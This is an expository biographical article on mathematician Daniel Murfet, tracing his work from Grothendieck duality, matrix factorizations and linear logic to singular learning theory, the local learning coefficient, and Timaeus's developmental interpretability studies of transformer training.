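# Daniel Murfet: from algebraic geometry and logic to singular learning theory

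## Mathematical training and work on geometry and logic

Daniel Murfet is an Australian mathematician who worked on algebraic geometry and logic for more than a decade before turning to the theory of deep learning and then to AI safety. He took his doctorate under Amnon Neeman at the Australian National University around 2008 and held postdoctoral posts, including one at the University of California, Los Angeles. The dated list of talks on his website, The Rising Sea, shows that he was giving seminars in Melbourne by November 2015, and he stayed at the University of Melbourne until early 2025. According to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, his profile on the site of MATS, an AI safety training programme, he then left academia to direct research at the nonprofit Timaeus. In June 2026 he joined the founding team of Resolution, which was at first called Sequent.

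His later work concerns AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including in situations that did not occur in training. These systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, written together as w. Engineers train a network by computing a loss, which measures how badly the network fits the data with its current parameters, and changing the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss.

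A singularity is a point where a shape defined by equations is not smooth. For example, the equation xy = 0 describes two lines that cross at the origin, which is the singularity. Murfet studied singularities in pure geometry for years before studying them in machine learning. The parameters that give a neural network its lowest loss also form a shape, usually one with singular points. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which Murfet later took up, builds on that fact.

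### The thesis

Algebraic geometers study a space through the functions on it. The simplest spaces, called affine, each correspond to a single ring, a system with addition and multiplication such as the polynomials in x and y. More general spaces, called schemes, consist of affine pieces glued together. A form of linear algebra works over any ring, with modules in place of vector spaces and elements of the ring as scalars.

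Every finite-dimensional vector space has a dual, and dualizing twice gives back the original space. Alexander Grothendieck's duality theory gives a similar result for complexes, which are sequences of modules and maps in which any two successive maps compose to zero. One dualizes a complex by mapping it into a single, suitably chosen "dualizing complex".

Neeman (2008), in *The homotopy category of flat modules, and Grothendieck duality*, describes a new form of this old theory. In 2005, Henning Krause and Peter Jørgensen placed the two sides of the duality inside much larger categories, one of complexes of injective modules and the other of complexes of projective modules. (A projective module is a direct summand of a module that has a basis, called a free module.) Srikanth Iyengar and Krause then showed that, over a sufficiently nice ring, multiplying by the dualizing complex gives an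 equivalence from the projective category to the injective one. This statement is cleaner than the classical one, but it seemed to hold only for affine spaces. A general scheme has very few projective objects, and some schemes have none except zero, so Neeman calls the projective category "nearly worthless on general schemes".

He avoided this problem by describing the same category without starting from projectives. He began with complexes of flat modules, a wider class of modules defined by the property that multiplying by them preserves inclusions of one module in another. He then identified a family of these complexes, gave six characterizations of it, and treated every member as zero. The result is equivalent to the category of complexes of projectives. Flat modules, unlike projective ones, have a sensible counterpart on every scheme, so the construction can be stated for any scheme.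 Murfet's thesis proved that it also works on any sufficiently nice scheme, including schemes with no nonzero projectives. Geometers could thus keep the category and its role in the duality even on schemes without the projectives originally used to define it.

Neeman called Murfet's theorem remarkable and listed it among the highlights of his own paper. As Murfet's supervisor, he was not a neutral judge, but he also relied on the theorem. He limited his paper to the affine case and based its wider geometric interest on Murfet's result.

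The name of Murfet's website also comes from Grothendieck. Murfet (2016), in *Welcome*, quotes the passage, which he found in an article by Colin McLarty. It compares the thing to be understood to a stretch of hard earth. The sea advances so quietly that nothing seems to happen, but it eventually surrounds the earth. The image suits someone who prefers to solve problems by building up general theory. Murfet filled the site with expository notes on algebraic geometry, homological algebra and category theory, which nLab, a wiki maintained by category theorists, describes as nice and reliable.

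### Matrix factorizations

The polynomial xy − zw has no factors: nobody can write it as a product of two simpler polynomials. With matrices one can. Let A have the rows (x, z) and (w, y), and let B have the rows (y, −z) and (−w, x). The first row of A times the first column of B gives xy − zw. The first row times the second column gives −xz + zx = 0. The second row behaves the same way, and so

AB = BA = (xy − zw) · I,

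where I is the identity matrix. A pair like this is a matrix factorization of the polynomial. David Eisenbud introduced the notion in 1980, as the Simons Center for Geometry and Physics recounts, to describe what happens when one resolves a module over a hypersurface, the shape on which a single polynomial vanishes. To resolve a module is to list its generators, then the relations among them, then the relations among the relations, and so on. Over a smooth space the process can be made to stop. At a singularity it may run forever, but on a hypersurface it eventually settles into a repeating pattern of two matrices: A, B, A, B.

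The example also shows why such pairs detect singularities. All four partial derivatives of xy − zw vanish at the origin and nowhere else, so the shape xy = zw has one singular point. At any other point of the shape, at least one variable is nonzero, say x, so one can divide by x near that point. Row and column operations then reduce A to a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and xy − zw, and B to one with entries xy − zw and 1. This is the trivial factorization, one times the polynomial, which carries no information. At the origin all four entries of A are zero, so one cannot divide by any of them, and the factorization stays nontrivial. Teleman (2016) states the general fact that the category of matrix factorizations of a function is supported on the function's critical points. Leuschke (2021) explains in *Matrix Factorizations and Knörrer Periodicity* that factorizations of a polynomial correspond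 to a particular class of modules over its hypersurface, the maximal Cohen–Macaulay modules. At a smooth point these modules are all free, so the non-free ones exist only because of the singularity.

Physicists also encountered matrix factorizations in Landau–Ginzburg models. A polynomial W, called the potential, determines each model. In the topological version, the model is a theory of fields on a two-dimensional surface, and its predictions do not change when one deforms the surface or moves things around on it. Different regions of the surface may have different potentials, with W on one side of a line and V on the other. Physicists call the dividing line a defect, and the possible defects are the matrix factorizations of V − W. When one of the two potentials is zero, the defect is a boundary. Two parallel defects can merge, which corresponds algebraically to taking a tensor product of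 their factorizations.

With the mathematical physicist Nils Carqueville, Murfet worked out what happens when such a line turns around. *Adjunctions and defects in Landau-Ginzburg models* (Carqueville and Murfet, 2012) describes a bicategory, a structure with three layers of data, which here are potentials, factorizations that lead from one potential to another, and maps between factorizations. Physical reasoning suggested that every defect should have a partner, the same line with its direction reversed, and that there should be rules for creating and annihilating the two as a pair. These rules must satisfy what Carqueville and Murfet call the Zorro moves, which allow a line bent into a Z to be pulled straight without changing anything. Their main theorem is that every factorization has such partners on both sides, called its left and right adjoints. Each is the dual factorization, with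 a shift that depends on the number of variables.

Existence had been expected, and the larger gain was in the formulas, which express the creation and annihilation maps through derivatives of the matrix. With them one can calculate the number the theory assigns to any diagram of lines and fields. Known results follow as special cases, including Anton Kapustin and Yi Li's formula for a disc and the Cardy condition, a deep consistency requirement. Carqueville and Murfet obtained the Cardy condition by evaluating one ring-shaped diagram in two ways, either shrinking the inner loop and then the outer one, or merging the loops first and shrinking the result. Their argument holds over any commutative ring of coefficients, whereas the earlier proof needed a field of characteristic zero. *Advances in Mathematics* published the paper in 2016, according to Murfet's University of Melbourne staff profile,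 *Dr Daniel MURFET*. The pair also wrote a guide to doing such computations and put software on GitHub that merges defects and computes Khovanov–Rozansky homology, an invariant used to tell knots apart.

### Proofs as linear maps

Ordinary logic lets a proof use an assumption any number of times, but linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in the 1980s, requires a proof to use each assumption exactly once unless it is marked with "!". A proof may copy or discard an assumption marked this way, written !A. A proof of A ⊸ B, the linear form of "A implies B", is then a procedure that uses up one A and produces one B.

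Murfet's *Logic and linear algebra* (2014) introduces this subject to algebraists, starting from Gerhard Gentzen's discovery about lemmas. When a proof establishes a lemma and later uses it, logicians say the proof contains a cut. Gentzen proved that one can remove every cut by systematically working the lemma's proof into each place that relies on it. The resulting proof may be far longer, but everything in it is explicit. Removing cuts is also the same as running a program. A proof of A ⊸ B is a function, a cut gives it an input, and eliminating the cut carries out the computation. Two proofs that differ only by such steps count as the same, much as mathematicians identify two solutions of a differential equation that are related by a symmetry.

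The article's running example is a proof that logicians call 2. It takes a procedure f from A to A, copies it, and composes the two copies into a procedure that applies f twice. Copying f requires the mark "!".

To turn such proofs into linear algebra, Murfet assigns a vector space V to A, and to A ⊸ A the space of linear maps from V to itself, in effect square matrices. The proof 2 should then become the operation that squares a matrix, and here there is an obstacle, because squaring is not linear. Double the matrix α and its square is multiplied by four. The remedy is a much larger vector space, the cofree coalgebra, which Moss Sweedler had described decades earlier and which serves as the meaning of "!". It contains a separate vector for every matrix α, written |∅⟩α, and the vector for α + β is not the sum of the vectors for α and β. A linear map on this space is therefore free to send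 |∅⟩α to anything at all. The map that belongs to 2 proceeds in three steps:

|∅⟩α → |∅⟩α ⊗ |∅⟩α → α ⊗ α → α∘α.

It copies the vector, reads off the matrix from each copy, and composes the two. Each step is linear, and together they square α.

Sweedler's space also contains vectors |ν⟩α, which represent an infinitesimal step from α in the direction ν. Applying the same three steps to one of these vectors gives αν + να. This is the derivative of squaring, the coefficient of h in (α + hν)². The derivative comes from the copying step, although the proof was not written to compute one. Murfet says that most of the article was well known, apart from some aspects of this interpretation in vector spaces. A few years later, Clift and Murfet (2017) proved in *Cofree coalgebras and differential linear logic* that the interpretation is a model of differential linear logic, an extension in which any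 proof can be differentiated.

### One operation for both subjects

In 2014 Murfet also tried to connect the logic to the geometry. *The cut operation on matrix factorisations* (Murfet, 2014) starts from a difficulty in the theory of defects. Suppose a matrix factorisation X goes from a potential in the variable x to a potential V in the variable y, and another, Y, goes from V to a potential in z. Their composite should involve only x and z. But once we stop treating y as a coefficient, each of its powers 1, y, y², y³ and so on becomes a separate basis element, and the composite is a matrix of infinite size.

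Murfet's solution keeps only the powers of y that remain nonzero when the partial derivatives of V are set to zero. For V = y³ the derivative is 3y², so only 1 and y remain. This makes the matrix finite but still too big, because it contains 2ᵐ copies of the true composite, where m is the number of middle variables, and half of the copies have their even and odd parts exchanged. He therefore added operators, which obey the rules of a Clifford algebra, to keep track of the copies and recover a single one. He proved that the resulting bicategory is equivalent to the original.

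He called the new composition "cut" and wrote it Y | X, with the same vertical bar that he used for the cut rule in his article on logic. Composing two factorizations eliminates the variable in the middle, as cut elimination removes the lemma in the middle of a proof. Murfet also sketches an interpretation in which the formula α ⊸ α corresponds to the factorizations that lead from a potential W back to itself, and !(α ⊸ α) to a geometric space with one point for each of them. The proof 2 becomes a family of factorizations over that space, with X | X above the point X. Such a family makes sense in algebraic geometry only if the entries of X | X are polynomial functions of the entries of X, which is true of the finite composition but not the infinite one.

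The paper's theorems are about geometry, however, and the link to logic takes up less than a page. In 2014 this link was a well-motivated plan, and Murfet announced the full version as forthcoming work.

### Derivatives of Turing machines

James Clift, who completed a master's thesis on Turing machines and differential linear logic in October 2017, joined Murfet in studying the derivatives of programs. Thomas Ehrhard and Laurent Regnier had shown how to differentiate any program in a suitable formal language. Their definition was well behaved, but it left open what the derivative computes when a program handles symbols, which can't vary by small amounts. Clift and Murfet studied this question for Turing machines, the standard idealized computers, with a finite set of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape.

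Clift and Murfet first had to express a Turing machine as a proof in linear logic. Girard had already done this, but his encoding uses second-order quantifiers to iterate the machine's basic step, and it is unclear how those should interact with derivatives. In *Encodings of Turing machines in Linear Logic* (2018), they therefore rebuilt his encoding so that the quantifiers enter only at the end, where they can be left off. Girard also encodes the whole tape as two binary numbers, whereas the natural small change to a tape is a change to one square, so they developed three further encodings that record the tape square by square.

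Clift and Murfet (2018) answer the main question in *Derivatives of Turing machines in Linear Logic*. They vary someone's confidence in a symbol, since the symbol itself cannot change slightly. The input is α with probability 1 − h and β with probability h, and the program draws afresh from this distribution every time it reads the input. The derivative of the program is the rate at which the probabilities of its outputs change as h moves away from zero. They call this naive probability because it treats several things as independent when they are not. Xu (2021), in *Smooth relaxation preserving Turing machines*, lists these for a running machine: the tape entries, the internal state and the direction in which the head moves.

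Clift and Murfet rejected ordinary probability, which would draw the input once and keep it, because the result would depend only on the function a program computes. Two quite different programs for the same function would then have the same derivative. Naive probability reflects how often a program uses each part of its input, and so gives some information about how the program works.

A small machine illustrates the difference. Its tape holds a counter n followed by a string of A's and B's. The machine shifts the string n places to the left, losing the letters that fall off the end, and fills the gap on the right with A's. Suppose the string has three letters and an observer is certain that the last two are A. The observer believes that the first letter is B and the counter is 0, but allows a small chance k that the letter is A and a small chance h that the counter is 2. The observer then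 learns that the machine has halted with an A in first place, so either belief may be mistaken.

Clift and Murfet let the observer revise both beliefs by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, with a loss that is high when the observed outcome seemed improbable. Under ordinary probability, the chance that the first letter ends up as B is (1 − h)(1 − k). The two beliefs enter this formula symmetrically, and descent from h = k = 0.05 leads straight to the point where the observer has reversed both. Under naive probability, the chance is (1 − h)²(1 − k), because the computation uses the counter twice. The gradient for h is then twice the gradient for k, and the observer ends up changing the counter to 2 and leaving the letter alone. In a more general class of cases, where any one of several possible culprits would explain the outcome, the naive observer blames the ones that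 the computation uses most.

If the third letter is a B, a counter of 2 no longer explains the outcome, because the shift would bring that B into first place. The descent still heads towards 2 at first, because the repeated draws give weight to histories in which the string moved one place, even though no counter the observer considers possible would move it by one. The descent turns round and reaches the right answer only once h has grown. Clift and Murfet call this behaviour strange.

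The paper then treats an entire program as the unknown. A universal Turing machine reads a description of another machine from its tape and imitates it. Replacing each binary digit of the description with a probability places the discrete set of programs inside a continuous space, as the corners of a high-dimensional cube. The probabilities act as parameters, and the loss measures how badly the uncertain program reproduces a set of required inputs and outputs. Clift and Murfet proved that gradient descent converges to a corner that solves the problem if it starts close enough, and that it moves away from corners that encode machines which fail. The result is local, so it does not guarantee convergence from the middle of the cube. The computation needed to evaluate the loss is manageable, growing like s² log(s)² for a machine with s states.

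Computer scientists who used gradient descent to search for programs had already made similar relaxations for practical reasons, and one group had adopted the same independence assumption. Clift and Murfet thought linear logic contributed a principled reason for choices that otherwise look arbitrary. Their cube was also the first geometric space in which Murfet had programs, parameters and a loss together, and he returned to it years later. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) made Turing machines the critical points of a potential on a space of noisy programs, and related the shape of the potential near such a point to the machine's internal structure.

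## How he came to singular learning theory and to alignment

Murfet had been following deep learning for several years when he and Clift finished their papers on Turing machines in 2018. He told the story to Daniel Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 episode of Filan's podcast AXRP. Friends and colleagues at UCLA had drawn his attention to neural networks between 2012 and 2014, when the field was taking off. He had always programmed, and at first he watched with interest from outside. Two results made him think the subject might have deep scientific content. One was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. The other was a 2017 paper by Joel Hestness and colleagues, who found that the error of neural networks falls along a predictable curve as the amount of training data grows.

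His early work in the area used mathematics he already knew. The Rising Sea lists a June 2016 talk with Huiyi Hu on linear logic and deep learning, and a 2019 colloquium on the mathematics of AlphaGo. "Logic and the 2-Simplicial Transformer" appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020. It modifies the transformer, the network design used in today's language models, so that its attention mechanism can relate three items at a time instead of two.

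Murfet was also looking for a mathematical theory of what these networks do. He opened Sumio Watanabe's 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, which claims that the geometry of singularities governs how statistical models learn. He thought this could not possibly be true, put the book away and looked at other things. When he came back to it, the people working on the theory were mostly Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, nearly all in Japan.

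### Why classical statistics fails for neural networks

A statistical model assigns a probability distribution over data to each parameter w. Many textbook theorems assume that different parameters give different distributions, and that even an infinitesimal change in the parameter changes the distribution. Watanabe calls a model regular if it meets both conditions and singular otherwise. In a regular model, the Bayesian posterior, which gives the probability of each parameter given the data, narrows into a bell curve around the best parameter.

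Neural networks violate these conditions. In a common type of network, one can double the weights leading into a unit and halve the weights leading out of it without changing what the network does. This symmetry exists throughout the network, and statisticians could discount it if it were the only one. Other redundancies exist only at certain parameter values. For example, a tiny network with two weights, a and b, might turn an input x into abx. If the right answer is always zero, every parameter with ab = 0 is perfect, and these parameters form two crossing lines. At most points on the lines, one weight can change freely while the other must stay at zero. At the crossing, either weight can change, but not both at once. The posterior spreads along this cross and never becomes a bell curve, however much data arrives.

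### Measuring complexity by volume

Watanabe's theory replaces the count of parameters with a measurement of volume. Start at a parameter w\* where the loss has a local minimum, let the loss rise by less than a small amount ε, and call the volume of nearby parameters that qualify V(ε). Watanabe found that, as ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, m is a positive whole number and λ is a positive rational number. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted his formula to the neighbourhood of a single parameter and named λ the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Murfet and Susan Wei were among the authors.

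Suppose the loss is x² + y². The points with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just x², the points fill a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. Each squared term adds 1/2 to λ, so where the loss is a sum of squares, the LLC is half the number of parameters that affect the loss. In a regular model with d parameters, it is d/2.

At a singularity, λ need not correspond to any such count. Lau and colleagues give the example x²y⁴, for which λ = 1/4. In a square of side 2, with ε = 0.0001, the region for x²y⁴ has an area of about 0.76, compared with 0.04 for the strip and 0.0003 for the disc. A lower LLC means that more of the nearby parameters do almost equally well, so it takes less precision to specify the solution. Lau and colleagues describe λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. *Understanding AI from the Inside*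 (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise presents the LLC as a measure of a network's effective local complexity.

### The trade-off between accuracy and complexity

To compare two kinds of solution, a Bayesian adds up the posterior probability in the region around each. The negative logarithm of this total, up to a constant that is the same for both regions, is the free energy, so the region with the lower free energy is the more probable. Watanabe's formula for it is approximately

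F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of data samples and L is the loss at the solution. The cost of inaccuracy grows in proportion to n, while the cost of complexity grows only with its logarithm.

Suppose a simple solution has loss 0.10 and λ = 2, and a more complex one has loss 0.08 and λ = 8. At 1,000 samples their free energies are about 114 and 135, so the simple solution is far more probable. The free energies are equal when 0.02n = 6 log n, at about 2,325 samples, and beyond that the complex solution is more probable. The odds change abruptly, from about 270 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 2,000 samples to more than 100,000 to 1 against it at 3,000. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which can shift the crossing point in a real case.

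Murfet told Filan that these jumps, which he calls phase transitions, are the main thing he would want a newcomer to know about the theory. As data accumulates, a regular model only refines its estimate, whereas a singular one can move to a qualitatively different solution. λ also governs how well a model predicts new data. If the model can represent the truth and one averages its predictions over the posterior, the expected error is about λ/n above the minimum. Murfet said that most of what he was explaining was Watanabe's work.

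### "Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good"

In October 2020, Murfet, Wei and four colleagues at the University of Melbourne set out the case for using this theory in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*. The paper begins with the Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule for choosing between models, which penalizes a model by (d/2) log n. By that rule one should almost never choose a large neural network, yet such networks predict well. The rule treats the posterior as a bell curve, which is wrong for singular models. For these models the correct penalty is λ log n, and λ can be far smaller than d/2.

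They made a similar objection to the popular idea that networks generalize well at "flat" minima of the loss. Researchers often measured flatness by curvature, but in a singular model the loss does not curve in some directions, and the exponent λ matters more than the curvature in the others.

In one set of experiments, Murfet and colleagues tested whether averaging over many parameters works better than using the single best one, as the theory predicts for singular models. They trained small networks, froze the early layers and drew samples from the posterior for the last one or two layers. Averaging gave lower error than the single best parameter in all four designs they tabulated. Bell-curve approximations did worse than the other methods by at least a factor of ten. Contrary to prediction, sampling two layers was often no better than sampling one. They suspected that the sampling method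 handled the singular geometry poorly.

They also estimated λ for a network with 21 parameters as it learned increasingly complicated functions. The estimates rose from 0.526 to 0.540 and then 0.555, whereas a regular model of that size would have a λ of 10.5. The rise is only weak evidence that λ grows with the function's complexity, because the steps are smaller than the spread of the first two estimates (about 0.025). But the gap from 10.5 is far too large to be explained by that noise. Strictly, the theory does not cover the kinked functions in these networks, but a smooth substitute gave almost the same numbers.

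In 2020 nobody knew how to estimate λ for a large modern network. It was also unclear how much a theory of Bayesian learning could explain about networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. The paper lists both as open problems.

### Susan Wei and the problem of estimation

Wei came to the subject from statistics. Her CV lists a doctorate from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 2014, a postdoc in Lausanne and an assistant professorship in biostatistics at the University of Minnesota. She joined the University of Melbourne in 2018. According to her staff profile there, she was a classically trained statistician who reinvented herself as a deep learning researcher after arriving. She also visited Google DeepMind in Sydney, and she dates her move to Monash University, where she is an associate professor, to December 2024. Monash lists her as first author of the 2020 paper's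 journal version, published in December 2023.

Murfet told Filan that he had been extremely pessimistic about estimating λ at scale. Finding it exactly for a single model could take a doctoral student and some hard algebraic geometry, and an estimate seemed to need accurate samples from a posterior that he thought nobody would ever describe well. Wei and Edmund Lau, a doctoral student whom she and Murfet supervised together, decided to try a cheap method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. It moves the parameter in small steps that lower the loss on a few examples at a time, and adds random noise to each step. For this purpose a further term pulls the parameter back towards its starting point w\*. The estimate is then

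λ ≈ (n / log n) × (average loss during the walk − loss at w\*).

If the loss hardly rises as the parameter wanders, the solution is simple.

Checking whether the method gave meaningful numbers required large models with a known λ. Miki Aoyagi had derived its exact value for deep linear networks, which multiply matrices together without the nonlinear steps of ordinary networks. Lau and colleagues found their estimates accurate in such networks with up to 100 million parameters. This surprised Murfet. He warned that linear networks are less degenerate than ordinary ones, and for language models he trusted changes in the estimate more than its absolute value.

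### Programs, errors and simplicity

Murfet also applied Watanabe's theory to the noisy programs that he and Clift had defined in 2018. In *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021), Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge treated the search for a program that fits given examples as Bayesian learning in a singular model. Their running example, detectA, is the task of finding a machine that accepts a string exactly when it contains an A. The noisy programs form a 30-dimensional space, and one solution belongs to a 14-dimensional family of solutions. λ is therefore at most (30 − 14)/2 = 8, whereas a regular model would have λ = 15. Estimates from sampling, which ranged from 3.2 to 8.1, were very rough but consistent with this limit.

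Clift and colleagues also proved that λ is at most a constant times the size of the smallest machine that solves the problem, measured as the number of states it uses times the number of symbols. This size is a version of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. A short program that makes mistakes can therefore be more probable than a longer correct one when there are few examples, until more data reverses the order. They suggested that gradient descent may so often fail to find programs because it gets stuck around wrong programs so degenerate that their free energy is lower than any solution's. They named such places "siren minima".

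The theorem gives only an upper limit on λ, so a long program can also have a low λ. This bears on a debate in AI safety. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger had considered what training might produce if it were biased towards programs with short descriptions, and some of the possibilities were alarming. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that nobody had shown that neural networks have this bias. Murfet told Filan that both sides were partly right. He thought the worry justified experiments, but that for singular models it was wrong to equate the simplicity favoured by Bayesian learning with short description.

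His counterexample came out of a conversation with his student Will Troiani, and Murfet and Troiani later worked it out in full. Suppose a machine misreads each entry of its program with a small probability h. If a single misreading can spoil the output, the chance of a wrong answer is proportional to h. Near a correct program the loss behaves like the square of this chance, so it is proportional to h². Now suppose the program corrects any single error. At least two errors must then coincide to do harm, which makes the chance proportional to h² and the loss to h⁴. The loss stays close to zero over a much larger region, and so λ is lower. In general, a program that has d possible kinds of misreading and corrects up to s errors has

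λ ≤ d / (2(s + 1)).

A program with ten kinds of misreading, each of which affects the output independently, has λ = 5. A longer program with sixteen kinds that corrects any single error has λ of at most 4. With enough data, Bayesian learning gives the longer program the higher probability, even though both compute the same function. Murfet compared this to giving someone instructions, where brevity doesn't help if the slightest slip ruins the result.

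Murfet and Troiani also analysed one machine for detectA on strings of one or two letters. Of its 30 possible single errors, 24 never change the answer. The other six can, for example by making the machine leave its accepting state after it has found an A. The effects of these six overlap, so the loss curves in only four independent directions.

In *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026), joint first authors Billy Snikkers and Rumi Salazar worked with Murfet and Troiani to recover a machine's internal structure by measurement. They used susceptibilities, which measure how one part of a machine responds to a small change in the distribution of inputs. They proved that certain symmetries in a machine's program reappear as symmetries in its table of susceptibilities, and that a simple pattern appears in the table if the machine sends accepted and rejected inputs through separate intermediate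 states. In experiments on 38,019 small machines that solve the same problem, the machines with separate paths formed a distinct cluster.

These results are about Turing machines, and it is unknown whether training gives neural networks a similar bias towards error correction. Murfet suggested that "backup heads", parts of a transformer that take over when another part is disabled, might be an example, but he called the connection speculation.

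### From learning theory to alignment

Murfet cared about singular learning theory before he cared about alignment. He began to connect the two after Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel emailed to ask what the theory could contribute to alignment. Murfet did not answer the first email, because he doesn't get to all his mail, but Gietelink Oldenziel persisted. Murfet then told him he did not think the theory was useful for alignment. The alignment research that made sense to him as a mathematician, such as that of Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, seemed far from statistical learning.

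He gave Filan two reasons for changing his mind. He had long admired Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote about the difficulty of controlling intelligent machines in *God & Golem* and *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Murfet accepted that the problem was serious, but it did not seem urgent while AI did not work. He later came to believe that AI would work, but did not revise his view of the problem. Gietelink Oldenziel's question made him notice that the two beliefs were inconsistent.

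The other reason concerned mathematics itself. Murfet saw mathematics as a collective human effort to understand the world, and had never been driven by competition or the pleasure of hard puzzles. He could make a small contribution that might otherwise have to wait decades, but this would achieve very little if machines would soon do the same work in seconds for a few cents of electricity. Whether that took ten years or thirty mattered little to him, because mathematics is such a long-term undertaking. The more he thought about it, the harder he found it to continue his old work.

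This second reason would apply equally to leaving pure mathematics for something other than alignment. Wiener's problem led Murfet to alignment in particular, and his training made the move practical. He had already begun to find the geometry of learning machines more motivating than his earlier subjects, so alignment was not a big jump. He also credited many personal conversations, above all with Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a former master's student who cared more about alignment than anyone else around Murfet. Farrugia-Roberts wrote his 2022 thesis on structural degeneracy in neural networks.

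In mid-2023 Murfet outlined a way to connect the two subjects. According to Watanabe's theory, a Bayesian learner can pass through a series of distinct solutions as it sees more data. If a neural network also goes through stages as it trains, researchers could study its internal structure by watching it form, much as developmental biologists study an embryo. Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and several of Murfet's students developed the idea into a research programme called developmental interpretability. A year later Murfet said the proposal had been quite speculative, because nobody had yet shown that training resembles Bayesian learning closely enough for the analogy to hold.

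## Timaeus: the people, the experiments and the objections

The founders of Timaeus began planning the organisation in June 2023 to run the experiments that developmental interpretability needed. They announced it later that year and named it after the dialogue in which Plato matches the elements to regular solids. Timaeus listed Jesse Hoogland as executive director in its launch announcement. Hoogland has a master's degree in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam and had co-founded a health technology startup before he turned to AI safety. He then trained at MATS under Evan Hubinger and worked as a research assistant in David Krueger's lab. Stan van Wingerden, who has the same degree from Amsterdam, had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm and took charge of operations and finances. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College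 London, handled strategy and outreach. Timaeus's first funding was a $142,000 grant through the funding platform Manifund. Hubinger was one of the grant's four main backers and also advised Timaeus.

One copy of the announcement credits Murfet only with establishing the research agenda, while a fuller copy lists him in the core team as research director. Both describe him as a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. A February 2025 copy of a paper with Hoogland still gives Melbourne as his affiliation. He joined Timaeus's staff when he left the university, in early 2025 according to his MATS profile. By January 2026, Timaeus had hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London and was hiring. Its research scientists reported to Murfet and its engineers to van Wingerden, by then director of engineering. The new jobs were contracts tied to grants of six months to a year.

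### Stages in the training of a small language model

The founders' announcement included the strongest criticism they knew of. Sudden transitions do occur when networks train, but it was unclear how common they are and whether they make a good target for alignment research. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported an early test in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Carroll, a co-author, introduced the paper on the forum LessWrong under its first title, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*.

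They trained a transformer with about three million parameters to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. It had two layers, each with eight attention heads, which let a transformer draw on earlier tokens. Throughout the 50,000 training steps, they estimated the LLC, the measure of a solution's complexity, and marked a boundary between stages wherever the estimate levelled off. They based this choice on the phase transitions in Watanabe's theory.

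| Training steps | Main change in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and begins to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some first-layer heads come to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | "Induction heads" form in the second layer |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

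The heads that form in the third and fourth stages work together as an induction circuit, which continues a phrase that has occurred before. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", an induction head finds the first "Harry" and copies what came after it. The first-layer heads make this possible by recording, at each token, which token preceded it.

The loss curve hardly shows these boundaries. The team also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear rule from examples in its input, and again found five stages. In that model, the LLC showed clear boundaries between stages, but standard measurements of the loss's curvature did not.

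Hoogland and colleagues drew the stage boundaries first and then searched for changes that matched them. Because many things change during training, this is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. But they found similar divisions when they repeated the training from different random starting points. They called the evidence preliminary and did not claim that changes in the LLC cause the changes in behaviour. The LLC also fell during the third stage, so the model became simpler while it was still learning. Watanabe's formula allows this, because a simpler solution with the same loss is more probable, but it has not been fully explained.

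Murfet had the original idea of using the LLC to divide up training, contributed substantially to earlier versions of the text and coordinated the project. George Wang, one of the first research assistants at Timaeus, led the work on the language model, and Hoogland led the work on the other model.

### Susceptibilities

A single LLC for the whole network can reveal that something has changed, but not what. Garrett Baker, Wang, Hoogland and Murfet introduced a finer measurement in *Structural Inference* (2025). They borrowed the idea from physics, where one learns about a material by applying a weak magnetic field and measuring the response. Here the disturbance is a slight increase in how often the token y follows the context x in the data. The response is the change in one component C of the network, such as an attention head. The susceptibility is

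χ = −Cov[φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)].

The parameters w come from a random walk around the trained network, like the one used to estimate the LLC. φ(w) is the rise in overall loss when only the weights in C move, ℓ(w) is the loss on predicting y after x, and L(w) is the average loss over all predictions. The covariance of φ and ℓ − L is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Suppose the walk visits two settings of w equally often. In one, φ is 0.1 and ℓ − L is 0; in the other, φ is 0.3 and ℓ − L is 0.4. The average product is 0.06 and the product of the averages is 0.04, so the covariance is 0.02 and χ = −0.02. χ is negative because disturbing C raises the loss on this prediction more than it raises the average loss.

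This covariance measures how the average of φ responds to a change in the data. Giving (x, y) a little extra weight h multiplies the posterior probability of each w by a factor that decreases as h(ℓ − L) increases. The average of φ then changes with h at a rate equal to this covariance, up to a constant. Researchers can therefore estimate how a network would respond to different data without retraining it.

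In the three-million-parameter model, each token has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. About 96% of their variation lies along a single direction. The second direction accounts for about 2%, but it separates tokens that continue a repeated phrase from other tokens, and the heads of the induction circuit from other heads. In a second 2025 paper, Wang, Baker, Andrew Gordon and Murfet tracked the susceptibilities through training and saw their spread along this second direction grow as the circuit formed.

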